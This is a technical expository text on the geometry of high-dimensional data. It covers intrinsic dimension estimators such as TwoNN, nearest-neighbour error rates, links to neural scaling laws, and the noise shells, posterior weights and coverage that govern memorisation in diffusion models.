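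Whether a prediction counts as interpolation under this definition also depends on how the data are represented. The number 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so predicting at 0.5 from examples at 0.4 and 0.6 is interpolation. Adding the square of each number as a second coordinate gives the point (0.5, 0.25), which lies just below the line joining (0.4, 0.16) and (0.6, 0.36). The same prediction then counts as extrapolation, although the squares add no information.

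Balestriero and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that whether a point lies in the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will predict there, and they call for a better geometric definition of extrapolation. Their title is true if extrapolation means predicting outside the convex hull, but it does not imply that high-dimensional prediction reaches far beyond the data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images lie outside the hull, even when 64 numbers describe each image, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

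Some non-local methods can also extrapolate reliably in a stronger sense, predicting in a region from which no training data came. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies functions of infinitely many variables whose influence declines from one variable to the next. It gives conditions under which the error outside the training region still falls as a power of the model's size, though possibly with a smaller exponent than inside. One of its main guarantees requires knowing in advance how fast this influence declines, which is again information that closeness alone does not provide.

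## Why do local methods often work on real data?

The Isomap face collection contains 698 pictures of one sculpted head, each 64 by 64 pixels. Every picture is a point with 4,096 coordinates, but the pictures differ only in the direction of the light and two camera angles. Those three numbers determine every pixel, so the pictures lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside the 4,096-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, here written $m$, is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

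Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, report a consensus that methods work in very high dimension only because the data are not truly high-dimensional. That is too strong as a general statement, since linear regression can learn a linear target from data that vary in a thousand independent directions. For local methods it is closer to the truth. Ting and Zhu mention low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason why nearest-neighbour classifiers stay accurate on data with many coordinates. (Clusters are another.)

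### Neighbours on a curved surface

Take points spread evenly over an ordinary sphere of radius 1, and place the sphere in a thousand-dimensional space at a random angle. All thousand coordinates now vary from point to point, but the distances between points are the same as before. The share of the sphere's area within straight-line distance $r$ of a point on it is exactly

$$F(r) = \frac{r^2}{4}.$$

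With 1,000 data points, the median distance to the nearest neighbour is therefore 0.053, or 4 per cent of the average distance between two points. With the same number of points but a thousand independent normal coordinates, it was 94 per cent of the typical distance.

Other smooth surfaces behave in the same way at short range, because a small enough piece of any of them is nearly flat. If $p(x)$ is the density of the data per unit of $m$-dimensional area, then

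$$F(r) \approx p(x)\,V_m\,r^m.$$

This is the small-ball formula with $m$ in place of $d$, so doubling the data multiplies the nearest-neighbour distance by $2^{-1/m}$, regardless of the number of coordinates.

How small a region must be to look nearly flat depends on how sharply the surface bends. On a circle, two points half a radius apart are only 1 per cent farther apart along the arc than in a straight line. A harder case is the curve whose thousand coordinates are $\cos(ju)$ and $\sin(ju)$ for $j=1,\dots,500$, all divided by $\sqrt{500}$. It has intrinsic dimension 1, since the single number $u$ determines every coordinate. With 100 random points on the curve, about five queries in six have no neighbour closer than 1.32, while a typical distance between points is 1.41. The points are too sparse to capture the curve's rapid turns. With 100,000 points, the nearest neighbour is typically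 0.006 away.

We cannot tell from a data set alone which of these situations applies. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* points out that a sufficiently twisted curve can pass through every point of any finite data set. Only the distribution behind the data has an intrinsic dimension, and estimating that dimension requires assuming some limit on how sharply the underlying surface can bend.

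### Measuring the dimension with two distances

The distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$, contain information about $m$. Suppose that the density is even within distance $r_2$. Exactly one data point lies closer than the second neighbour, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The chance that it lies within $r_2/t$ of the centre is the share of the ball's volume there, which is $t^{-m}$. Therefore

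$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > t\right) = t^{-m} \qquad (t\ge1).$$

The density has dropped out, and so have the units of measurement. Setting the probability to one half gives a median ratio of $2^{1/m}$.

| Intrinsic dimension | Median ratio of second to first distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1.035 |
| 100 | 1.007 |

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues turned this law into an estimator called TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). They compute the ratio at every data point and plot $-\ln(1-F)$ against the logarithm of the ratio, where $F$ is the share of points with a smaller ratio. They then fit a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the estimated dimension. They leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can change the slope. For 2,500 points from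 a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the slope was 6.05 with these ratios and 22.16 without them.

A simpler version uses the fact that the logarithm of the ratio has an exponential distribution with mean $1/m$. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, use as a starting point, is

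$$\hat m = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n \ln(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}.$$

Here is the calculation for five points.

| Point | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.05 | 0.049 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.12 | 0.113 |
| C | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| D | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.40 | 0.336 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.90 | 0.642 |

The logarithms add up to 1.364, so the estimate is $5/1.364 = 3.7$. The median ratio alone gives $\ln 2/\ln 1.25 = 3.1$. This form also appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate, because the relative error is about $1/\sqrt n$, or 45 per cent here. With 10,000 points it would be about 1 per cent if the density were locally uniform.

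The older estimator of Levina and Bickel uses $k$ neighbours of each point instead of two:

$$\hat m_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

With $k=2$ this is one divided by the logarithm in the table. But Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all points, which gives 7.7 for the table because point A alone contributes 20.5. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani recommended averaging the inverses instead, which for $k=2$ gives exactly the maximum-likelihood form of TwoNN. At the 10 to 20 neighbours that Levina and Bickel used, the choice of average matters much less. Using more neighbours makes each local estimate steadier, but it also requires an even density and a nearly flat surface over a larger region.

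### Bias in high dimension and under noise

In simulations by Facco and colleagues, TwoNN gave estimates of 2.01 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they joined to remove the edges. In higher dimensions, the estimate can be far too low. In the earlier example of a million normal points in a thousand dimensions, the nearest neighbour is at a distance of 40.6 and the second is on average 0.17 farther away. The average logarithm of the ratio of the two distances is therefore about 0.0042, which gives an estimate of about 240 dimensions.

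These estimates fall short because, as with the small-ball formula, the density varies greatly across such a large ball. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension for both TwoNN and the older estimator. In the benchmarks of *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, most estimators performed well up to about six dimensions and poorly above that.

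Missing neighbours near an edge also usually lower the estimate. Facco and colleagues attribute an overestimate on cubes and normal data to sharp boundaries, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with the geometry, and normal data have no sharp boundary.

The estimated intrinsic dimension of 240 is wrong, but it is more useful than the true dimension of 1,000 for predicting how the distance to the nearest neighbour changes as points are added. Going from a million points to a billion reduced that distance from 40.6 to 39.5, or about 3 per cent. A dimension of 240 predicts a reduction of 2.8 per cent, while 1,000 predicts 0.7 per cent. The estimate works better because it measures how fast the number of points grows with distance at the scale where the neighbours are.

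Noise has the opposite effect and raises the estimated dimension. A flat sheet with a little noise in every direction is two-dimensional at large scales, but a patch about the size of the noise is as thick as it is wide. With more data, the distances between nearest neighbours shrink to that size and the estimate rises. Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation on random subsets. For 50,000 points on a plane with slight noise in 20 directions, subsets of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of 2, and larger subsets gave higher estimates.

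Another remedy is to skip the closest neighbours. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) derives the distribution of the ratio between the distances to any two neighbours, such as the eighth and the sixteenth. For each point, Di Noia and colleagues use the largest neighbourhood in which the density still looks constant. This test requires the dimension, so they start with the TwoNN estimate and alternate between choosing the neighbourhoods and estimating the dimension until both settle.

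### Measured values for images

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues applied the older estimator to popular image collections, including ImageNet, where each picture consists of 150,528 numbers. They first checked it on artificial pictures of dogs from an image generator with ten free inputs, and got estimates close to ten. Newer work shows how much estimates for real pictures depend on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on the Isomap faces and on images of the digit 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Di Noia and colleagues measured all of MNIST and a smaller collection called OptDigits.

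| Images | Coordinates | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomap faces | 4,096 | 3.5 to 25.7, depending on method | *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* |
| MNIST, digit 1 only | 784 | 7.9 to 84.7, depending on method | *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* |
| MNIST, all digits | 784 | 13.5 (TwoNN: 15.2) | Di Noia and colleagues |
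| OptDigits | 64 | 8.1 (TwoNN: 10.4) | Di Noia and colleagues |
| MNIST, all digits | 784 | 7 to 13 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | Pope and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | Pope and colleagues |

The wide ranges in the first two rows come from two methods based on principal component analysis. The other six methods gave 3.5 to 5.9 for the faces and 7.9 to 13.0 for the ones. The ranges from Pope and colleagues come only from varying the number of neighbours from 3 to 20. *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials* (2025) finds similarly low values for descriptions of electrons in materials, and recommends treating them as method-dependent estimates rather than exact quantities.

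So the exact estimates are unreliable, but nearly all are far below the number of pixels. For large and varied collections such as ImageNet, the known bias suggests that the true value may be well above the estimate.

### Estimates inside neural networks

Each layer of a neural network turns a picture or text into a new list of numbers. Many studies have estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer, and most found that it rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) found this pattern in four image networks with three different estimators. The values were much less certain, since two variants of the paper's own method, which uses the angles between neighbours as well as their distances, differed by 100 to 214 dimensions at the peak.

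Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise. Most network layers stretch distances by at most some factor $L$. Such a layer sends every point within distance $r$ of an input to within $Lr$ of the corresponding output. The ball of radius $Lr$ around the output therefore contains at least as much of the data as the ball of radius $r$ around the input. If the share of data near the input shrinks as $r^m$, the share near the output cannot shrink any faster, so the exponent, which is the dimension, cannot increase.

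Yet Schulte and Rügamer's own estimates for the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, from 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, increased in the early layers. They conclude that the estimates do not indicate the true dimension even in relative terms, which follows from the proof. The estimates can still describe how crowded a layer's representations are at the distances found in the sample, and a neighbour search in that layer depends on this crowding. A layer that stretches small differences can make neighbours less distinct without adding any dimensions.

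### Nearest-neighbour rates that depend on the intrinsic dimension

If the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is of order $(k/n)^{1/m}$, the earlier balance between distance and noise goes through with $m$ in place of $d$. The squared error then falls as

$$n^{-2/(2+m)}.$$

Samory Kpotufe proved in 2011 that $k$-nearest-neighbour regression achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, even when $m$ is unknown. He assumed that the target has a limited slope and that shrinking a ball around the query by a factor $t$ divides its share of the data by at most a constant times $t^m$. The assumption about the data covers smooth surfaces and some sets that are not surfaces.

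The method can strike this balance by choosing $k$ from the distances it observes. As $k$ grows, the distance to the $k$th neighbour starts small and rises quickly if the intrinsic dimension $m$ is low, but starts large and hardly rises if $m$ is high, so the choice of $k$ automatically adapts to $m$. Each query can have its own $k$, which helps if the dimension differs between regions. *Manifold-Adaptive Dimension Estimation* proves a related result for a nearest-neighbour estimator of $m$.

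At this rate, halving the error takes 4 times as much data for $m=2$ and about 180 times as much for $m=13$, a typical estimate for MNIST. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw MNIST pixels labelled about 95 per cent of the digits correctly. At $m=43$, the highest estimate for ImageNet, halving the error takes 6 million times as much data. Low intrinsic dimension can therefore explain why nearest-neighbour methods work on digits, but it can't fully explain why any method works on ImageNet.

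Pope and colleagues tested whether neural networks also depend on the intrinsic dimension. They generated pictures of two dog breeds from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs and trained a network to tell the breeds apart. With more free inputs, the network needed more pictures to reach the same accuracy. Changing the resolution, from 16 to 256 pixels across, made almost no difference. Their method partly guaranteed this second result, because they enlarged pictures by repeating pixels, which adds coordinates but no information.

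### Intrinsic dimension and neural scaling laws

The error of a large neural network tends to fall as a power of its number of parameters $N$, a regularity known as a scaling law. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the intrinsic dimension of the data sets the exponent. Suppose that a network with $N$ parameters divides an $m$-dimensional surface into about $N$ pieces and fits a linear function on each. The pieces have a width of about $N^{-1/m}$. A linear fit to a smooth curved function over a width $h$ is wrong by about $h^2$, so the squared error is about $h^4$, or

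$$N^{-4/m}.$$

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation by training one network to imitate another on inputs whose dimension they could vary. Language models are a harder test. Kaplan and other colleagues had found that the loss of language models fell as $N^{-0.076}$, which would imply an intrinsic dimension of about 53. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that subtracts the part of the loss that no model could remove, and found an exponent of 0.34, which implies a dimension of about 12.

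The theory is about the removable part of the loss, so the second figure, 12, is the fairer comparison. But the theory is hard to test when the implied dimension changes from 53 to 12 with the form of the fitted curve, especially when the measured dimension is also unreliable. The factor 4 also assumes a particular smoothness, and a different smoothness would change the implied dimension. Other mechanisms predict power laws without assuming that the data lie near a surface. Eric Michaud and colleagues derived a power law in 2023 by assuming that a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and that this frequency follows a power law. The link to intrinsic dimension is well supported in controlled experiments, but it remains a conjecture for language models.

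### How learned features change which points are near

Pixel distance can be a poor measure of similarity even when few things vary between images. Suppose the images show a white square car, 10 pixels wide, on a black background. Moving the car sideways by $s$ pixels changes $20s$ pixels as long as $s$ is at most 10, so the distance between the two images is $\sqrt{20s}$. Beyond that, the two car positions no longer overlap and the distance stays at 14.1, so an image with the car moved 100 pixels is no farther from the original than one with the car moved 10 pixels.

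Because of the square root, the number of positions within distance $r$ grows as $r^2$, so a neighbour-based estimator would give two dimensions at that scale although only one thing varies. A similar effect may contribute to Levina and Bickel's estimate of 4.3 for the faces. They suggest that the extra dimension arises because representing different poses takes more than one basic image. That would explain why the pictures do not fit in a low-dimensional flat space, but it would not explain the extra dimension, because a curved surface with three parameters is still three-dimensional.

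A network can learn features in which distance reflects position. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an article from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a network trained to predict the next frame of a simulation of a car in a valley. The network's internal vectors for the frames formed a curve on which neighbouring points corresponded to neighbouring positions of the car. When the researchers moved a vector along this curve, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between distant points on the curve, the prediction became garbled. Short distances between these vectors were meaningful, but the space between far-apart vectors was mostly empty. The article also reports that language models place the months of the year around a loop, with January near December.

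Local methods can be much more accurate when the distance uses only the coordinates that affect the target. In the earlier example with a thousand normal coordinates and the target $f(x)=x_1$, averaging the 200 nearest of a million examples gave a squared error of 0.82. If the distance used only the first coordinate, the same average would have an error of about 0.005, almost all of it from noise in the answers.

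However, nearest-neighbour search does not find that coordinate, so a person or another method must find it first. In a system that searches over learned features, the network did this non-local part of the learning during training. The features also suit some questions better than others. A representation that kept only the car's position would give useful neighbours for predicting where the car goes next, but not for predicting its colour.

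### Noise, and the corners of a cube

Real data rarely lie exactly on a surface because every coordinate is noisy, but this noise can affect the choice of neighbours less than it affects the dimension estimate. In the earlier example of 1,000 points on a sphere in a thousand-dimensional space, adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every coordinate of the data and the query increases each squared distance by about 0.2. The distance to the nearest neighbour rises from 0.05 to about 0.45, and the TwoNN estimate rises from 2 to about 60. But the increase in squared distance varies by only about 0.008 from one data point to the next, so the ranking is largely intact. The point that now appears nearest is typically about 0.07 from the query on the noiseless sphere.

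With ten times as much noise, the apparent nearest neighbour is typically about 0.45 away on the sphere. That is still much closer than the average distance of 1.33, even though the noise in each coordinate is about three times as large as the signal. This fits the theorem by Vandaele and colleagues on when noise preserves the ranking.

Conversely, the corners of a cube have a low fractal dimension, but their nearest neighbours are not much closer than the other corners. Their fractal dimension is zero, like that of every finite set. Yet among 1,000 random corners of a 100-dimensional unit cube, a corner's nearest neighbour is typically 5.8 away, and an average corner is 7.1 away. Around the nearest neighbour's distance, the number of corners within a given distance grows roughly as the 47th power of that distance, so searching among them is as hard as searching in a space of nearly 50 dimensions.

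Alonso (2015), in *A Hausdorff Dimension for Finite Sets*, proposes a dimension for finite sets that avoids the value of zero by covering the set with groups of at least two points. The dimension is finite only if every point has a neighbour closer than the largest distance in the set. To show why the condition has to hold for every point, Alonso takes the eight corners of a cube and measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, so all the corners are at distance 1 from one another. Sliding one corner along an edge until it almost touches the next can make the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance arbitrarily large, but each of the other six corners is still equally far from all the rest.

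## How likely is a noisy point to land near a training point?

Diffusion models, a leading type of generative model, learn by removing noise. The training procedure picks a training point $x$, makes a noisy copy of it, and adjusts a neural network so that its output comes closer to $x$. The network thereby becomes a denoiser, a function that estimates the clean point from a noisy copy

$$y = x+\sigma z,$$

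where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $z$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly while $\sigma$ falls towards zero.

What the network can learn depends on where the noisy copies land. A noisy copy can be "near a training point" in three senses. It may be close to its own source, or far from its source but still closer to it than to any other training point. A noisy copy of a point outside the training set may also land where noisy copies of training points land. In high dimension these three events have very different probabilities.

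### The noise shell

The squared distance from a noisy copy to its source is $\sigma^2\|z\|^2$, a sum of $d$ independent terms. It has mean $\sigma^2 d$ and standard deviation $\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$. When $d$ is large, the distance itself is therefore about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, with a standard deviation of about $0.71\sigma$ that barely depends on $d$. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 coordinates, so the distance is $55.4\sigma \pm 0.7\sigma$.

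The Chernoff bound shows how rarely a copy lands much closer. The chance that it lies within half the usual distance is at most

$$\min_{\theta>0}\; e^{\theta d/4}(1+2\theta)^{-d/2} = \left(\tfrac12 e^{3/8}\right)^d \approx 0.7275^d,$$

with the minimum at $\theta=3/2$. For $d=3{,}072$ this is below $10^{-424}$.

| Dimension | Usual distance from source | Chance of landing within half of it |
|---|---|---|
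| 1 | $\sigma$ | 38% |
| 10 | $3.2\sigma$ | 0.9% |
| 100 | $10\sigma$ | $10^{-15}$ |
| 3,072 | $55.4\sigma$ | below $10^{-424}$ |

Almost all noisy copies of a point therefore lie in a thin spherical layer around it, the noise shell. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, define it using an inequality by Béatrice Laurent and Pascal Massart. For any $c>0$, a noisy copy satisfies

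$$\sigma^2\left(d-2\sqrt{cd}\right) \le \|y-x\|^2 \le \sigma^2\left(d+2\sqrt{cd}+2c\right)$$

with probability at least $1-2e^{-c}$. Dodson and colleagues use $c=5$, which guarantees 98.7 per cent. In 3,072 dimensions the shell then runs from $53.1\sigma$ to $57.7\sigma$ and actually contains about 99.9 per cent of the copies. Its thickness is roughly $2\sqrt c\,\sigma$ in any high dimension, so it becomes thinner relative to its radius as coordinates are added.

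Other definitions differ slightly. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) gives a thickness of $3\sqrt2\,\sigma$, which is three standard deviations on each side. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also describes thin shells, but its printed formula allows a deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}$ for a failure probability $\delta$. For $\delta=5$ per cent, this deviation is larger than the radius, so the formula describes a solid ball. The factor $\sqrt d$ in the deviation is unnecessary, and Dodson and colleagues' tighter version does support the picture of thin shells.

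### Is another training point closer?

Suppose another training point $x'$, a rival, lies at distance $r$ from the source $x$. Subtracting one squared distance from the other gives

$$\|y-x'\|^2-\|y-x\|^2 = r^2-2\sigma\langle z,\,x'-x\rangle.$$

The inner product is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $r$. The rival is closer when the whole expression is negative, which happens with probability

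$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The dimension has dropped out. The noise moves the point a long way, but almost all of that movement is at right angles to the line from $x$ to $x'$ and adds the same amount to both squared distances. Only the movement along the line can bring the rival closer. (In the earlier theorem on noise and neighbour ranking every point was noisy, so the dimension did matter.)

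For a thousand CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between −1 and 1, $r=22$ and $\sigma=2$ are realistic values. The noisy copy is then about 111 from its source, five times the distance between the source and the rival. It is about 113 from the rival, only 2 per cent farther, yet the chance that the rival is closer is $\Phi(-5.5)$, or about one in 50 million.

With $n$ rivals at distance $r$ or more, the expected number that are closer than the source is at most $n\,\Phi(-r/2\sigma)$. Since $\Phi(-t)$ falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$, this number is small as long as $r/2\sigma$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. A noisy copy therefore remains closest to its source up to about

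$$\sigma = \frac{r}{2\sqrt{2\ln n}}.$$

For a thousand rivals this is $r/7.4$, where the expected number of closer rivals is 0.1. For a million it is $r/10.5$.

This limit is cautious because it allows for every rival being as close as the nearest one. In the earlier example of 1,000 points on an ordinary sphere, only a few points are nearly that close. Integrating over the sphere gives an expected number of closer rivals of $500\sigma^2$, which reaches 0.1 at $\sigma=0.014$. The median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.053, so the limit in this example is about $r/3.7$.

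### Posterior weights

Finding the closest training point does not say how confident we can be that it is the source. If every training point is equally likely to be the source, Bayes' rule gives training point $x_i$ the posterior weight

$$w_i(y) = \frac{e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

These are the Gaussian kernel weights from the house-price example, with the noise strength $\sigma$ as the bandwidth. The denoiser with the smallest expected squared error on noisy training points is the weighted average

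$$\hat x(y) = \sum_i w_i(y)\,x_i.$$

The function with the lowest error on a finite training set is therefore a kernel average of the training points, which makes it a local method. When one point's weight is close to 1, the average nearly equals that point.

For a rival at distance $r$, the logarithm of its weight relative to the source's is normal with mean $-r^2/2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $r/\sigma$. Dodson and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for all the rivals together. Let $r$ be the distance from the source to its nearest neighbour in a training set of $n$ points. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the source has a weight of at least $q$ if

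$$\sigma \le \frac rb, \qquad b = u+\sqrt{u^2+2\ln\frac{nq}{1-q}},$$

where $u$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta/n$, and $q$ is any share between one half and 1. For $n=1{,}000$, $q=0.95$ and $\delta=0.05$, $b$ is 9.8. This is stricter than the earlier 7.4, partly because the source now has to hold 95 per cent of the weight and not just be the closest point.

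For 20 images sampled from a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the guarantee held up to an average of $\sigma=2.25$, which implies an average distance of 22 to the nearest neighbour. The average largest weight Dodson and colleagues measured fell to 0.95 at about the same noise level, so the guarantee is nearly tight. The second half of their theorem guarantees that the source's weight is low once the noise is strong enough, but it is much looser. Guaranteeing a weight of at most 0.6 required an average $\sigma$ of 22.5, ten times as much noise.

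*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) calculates the noise level at which the other training points combined typically begin to outweigh the source, though it doesn't guarantee that the change happens there. It treats their total weight as a random energy model, which physicists introduced as a simple model of glass. The predicted transition agreed well with simulations even for moderately large $n$.

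A short calculation shows how far this can be from the cautious limit. Suppose all the training points are at distance $r$ from one another, as independent random points in high dimension nearly are. Part of the noise's effect is then common to all the rivals, and the part peculiar to each rival has half the variance. Averaging over the second part gives the rivals a typical total weight of about

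$$n\,e^{-r^2/4\sigma^2}$$

relative to the source. This reaches 1 at $\sigma = r/(2\sqrt{\ln n})$, or $r/5.3$ for a thousand points. The source thus survives about 40 per cent more noise than the cautious limit allows.

When the noise is weak, the best-fitting denoiser switches abruptly between training points. Suppose two training points a distance $r$ apart outweigh all others. Each has half the weight on the boundary between them, and moving the noisy point a distance $s$ parallel to the line joining them changes the logarithm of their weight ratio by $rs/\sigma^2$. Going from 95 per cent on one to 95 per cent on the other therefore takes a movement of only $5.9\sigma^2/r$. With $r=22$ and $\sigma=2$ this is about 1.1, although the noisy point is more than 100 from both training points. Zhou and colleagues argue that a neural network tends to learn a smoother function than this.

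### Coverage

A model should be able to produce images outside its training set, and whether it can depends on whether training has prepared the denoiser for noisy copies of those images. Dodson and colleagues measure this by coverage, the probability that a noisy copy of a new point lies in the noise shell of at least one training point at the same noise level.

Let $r$ be the distance from the fresh point to its nearest training point. The squared distance from the noisy copy to that training point is

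$$\sigma^2\|z\|^2+r^2+2\sigma r g,$$

where $g$ is standard normal. Its average is $\sigma^2d+r^2$, while the shell ends at a squared distance of $\sigma^2(d+2\sqrt{cd}+2c)$. The average falls inside the shell once $r^2$ is smaller than the extra allowance, which requires

$$\sigma \ge \frac{r}{\sqrt{2\sqrt{cd}+2c}}.$$

For $d=3{,}072$ and $c=5$, coverage therefore begins near $r/16$, where the chance of entering this shell is about one half. The limit depends on the fourth root of the dimension for the same reason that the earlier threshold for ranking noisy neighbours does.

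Dodson and colleagues prove bounds on coverage that use only distances between clean points. Let $G(t)$ be the probability that a noisy copy lies both in its own source's shell and in the shell of a point at distance $t\sigma$ from the source. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent fresh points and $D_{\min}$ the distance from $X$ to the nearest of $n$ random training points. Then

$$\mathbb E\!\left[G\!\left(\frac{D_{\min}}{\sigma}\right)\right] \;\le\; \text{coverage} \;\le\; 2e^{-c}+n\,\mathbb E\!\left[G\!\left(\frac{\|X-X'\|}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

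where the coverage is an average over training sets. The lower bound counts only the nearest training point's shell. The upper bound allows for a copy that misses its own shell, which has probability at most $2e^{-c}$, and then adds up the chances of entering each of the $n$ training shells as if they never overlapped.

On CIFAR-10 training sets of 1,000 images, the lower bound was almost indistinguishable from the measured coverage. This makes sense because a copy too far from the nearest training point to be in its shell is usually too far from the others too. The upper bound is of little use at high noise, where the copy may lie in hundreds of shells at once and the sum far exceeds 1.

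The onset of coverage depends on the chosen shell thickness, so it is not a sharp physical boundary. It moves to about $r/11$ with $c=1$ and to about $r/19$ with $c=10$.

*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses "coverage" differently, to mean the share of the probability within a fixed radius of a point, without reference to noise shells. It finds that models memorise points where this share is low and generalise where it is high. Dodson and colleagues associate high shell coverage with a risk of memorisation, but the two findings do not contradict each other because they concern different quantities.

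### Between r/16 and r/7.4

With 1,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions, coverage begins at a lower noise level than the one needed to hide which training point a noisy point came from. The table assumes that the fresh point is at distance $r$ from its nearest training point, and that 1,000 other candidate sources lie at distance $r$ from a training point.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Chance that a fresh point's noisy copy enters the nearest training point's shell | Expected rivals closer than the source to a noisy training point |
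|---|---|---|
| $r/24$ | 0.02% | $2\times10^{-30}$ |
| $r/16$ | 51% | $6\times10^{-13}$ |
| $r/12$ | 92% | 0.000001 |
| $r/8$ | 99% | 0.03 |
| $r/6$ | 99.7% | 1.4 |
| $r/4$ | 99.8% | 23 |

At noise levels between $r/16$ and $r/7.4$, most noisy copies of fresh points lie in a training point's shell, where training pushes the network to return the training point at the shell's centre. Given these copies, the best-fitting denoiser also tends to return one training point or a blend of a few. At $\sigma=r/10$, the logarithm of the weight ratio between two training points equally far from the fresh point and $r$ apart has a standard deviation of 10, so one or a few training points usually hold most of the weight. Dodson and colleagues call the range where coverage and the largest weight are both high the "danger zone" for memorisation. For a nearest-neighbour distance of 22, $r/16$ and $r/7.4$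 are 1.4 and 3.0. In a set of 2,000 CIFAR-10 cars, the measured curves of coverage and largest weight crossed at a noise level near 1.9.

The window exists because the onset of coverage, as a fraction of $r$, falls with the dimension as $d^{-1/4}$, while the limit for identifying the source depends on the number of rivals and not on the dimension. With 1,000 points and $c=5$, the two limits coincide at about 100 dimensions, and below that the source can become ambiguous before coverage sets in. In 3,072 dimensions they would coincide only with about $10^{14}$ points. More data also lower both limits by reducing $r$, but slowly. At an intrinsic dimension of 13, a thousand times as much data multiplies $r$ by 0.59.

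Coverage, however, requires only that a noisy copy be at the right distance from a training point. If a fresh point is at distance $r=12\sigma$ from a training point $x_1$, its noisy copies usually lie in the shell of $x_1$, but along the line from $x_1$ to the fresh point they are about 12 standard deviations from the noisy copies of $x_1$. A cut halfway along this line separates the two groups with an error rate of $\Phi(-6)$, or one in a billion. So training almost never produces examples in the part of the shell where the fresh point's noisy copies land. A denoiser could return $x_1$ for noisy copies of $x_1$ and the fresh point for noisy copies of the fresh point, and its training error would hardly change.

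High coverage therefore leads to memorisation only if the network responds the same way everywhere on the shell, for example because it has learned to respond to distance and not to this particular direction. That is plausible for a network that was not trained on the fresh point, but it does not follow from the geometry of the shells.

Song and colleagues measure overlap in a way that takes direction into account. Their Bhattacharyya coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no territory. For two normal distributions of strength $\sigma$ at distance $r$ it equals

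$$e^{-r^2/8\sigma^2},$$

which does not depend on the dimension and equals exactly $1/n$ at the cautious limit for identifying the source. In a compressed representation of the ImageNet photographs, they found practically no overlap between noisy training points over the first four-fifths of the way from clean images to pure noise.

### Many denoisers fit the same training data

At low noise, the shells do not intersect. Two shells of equal size can intersect only if their centres are closer than twice the outer radius. In 3,072 dimensions with $c=5$, this rules out any intersection when $\sigma$ is below $r/115$, where $r$ is now the smallest distance between any two training points. For CIFAR-10, Dodson and colleagues put this limit at a noise level of about 0.2.

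**Theorem.** Suppose the training points' shells are pairwise disjoint and the noise falls only within them. Then any denoiser that returns $x_i$ everywhere in the shell of $x_i$, for every $i$, minimises the training error, whatever it returns outside the shells.

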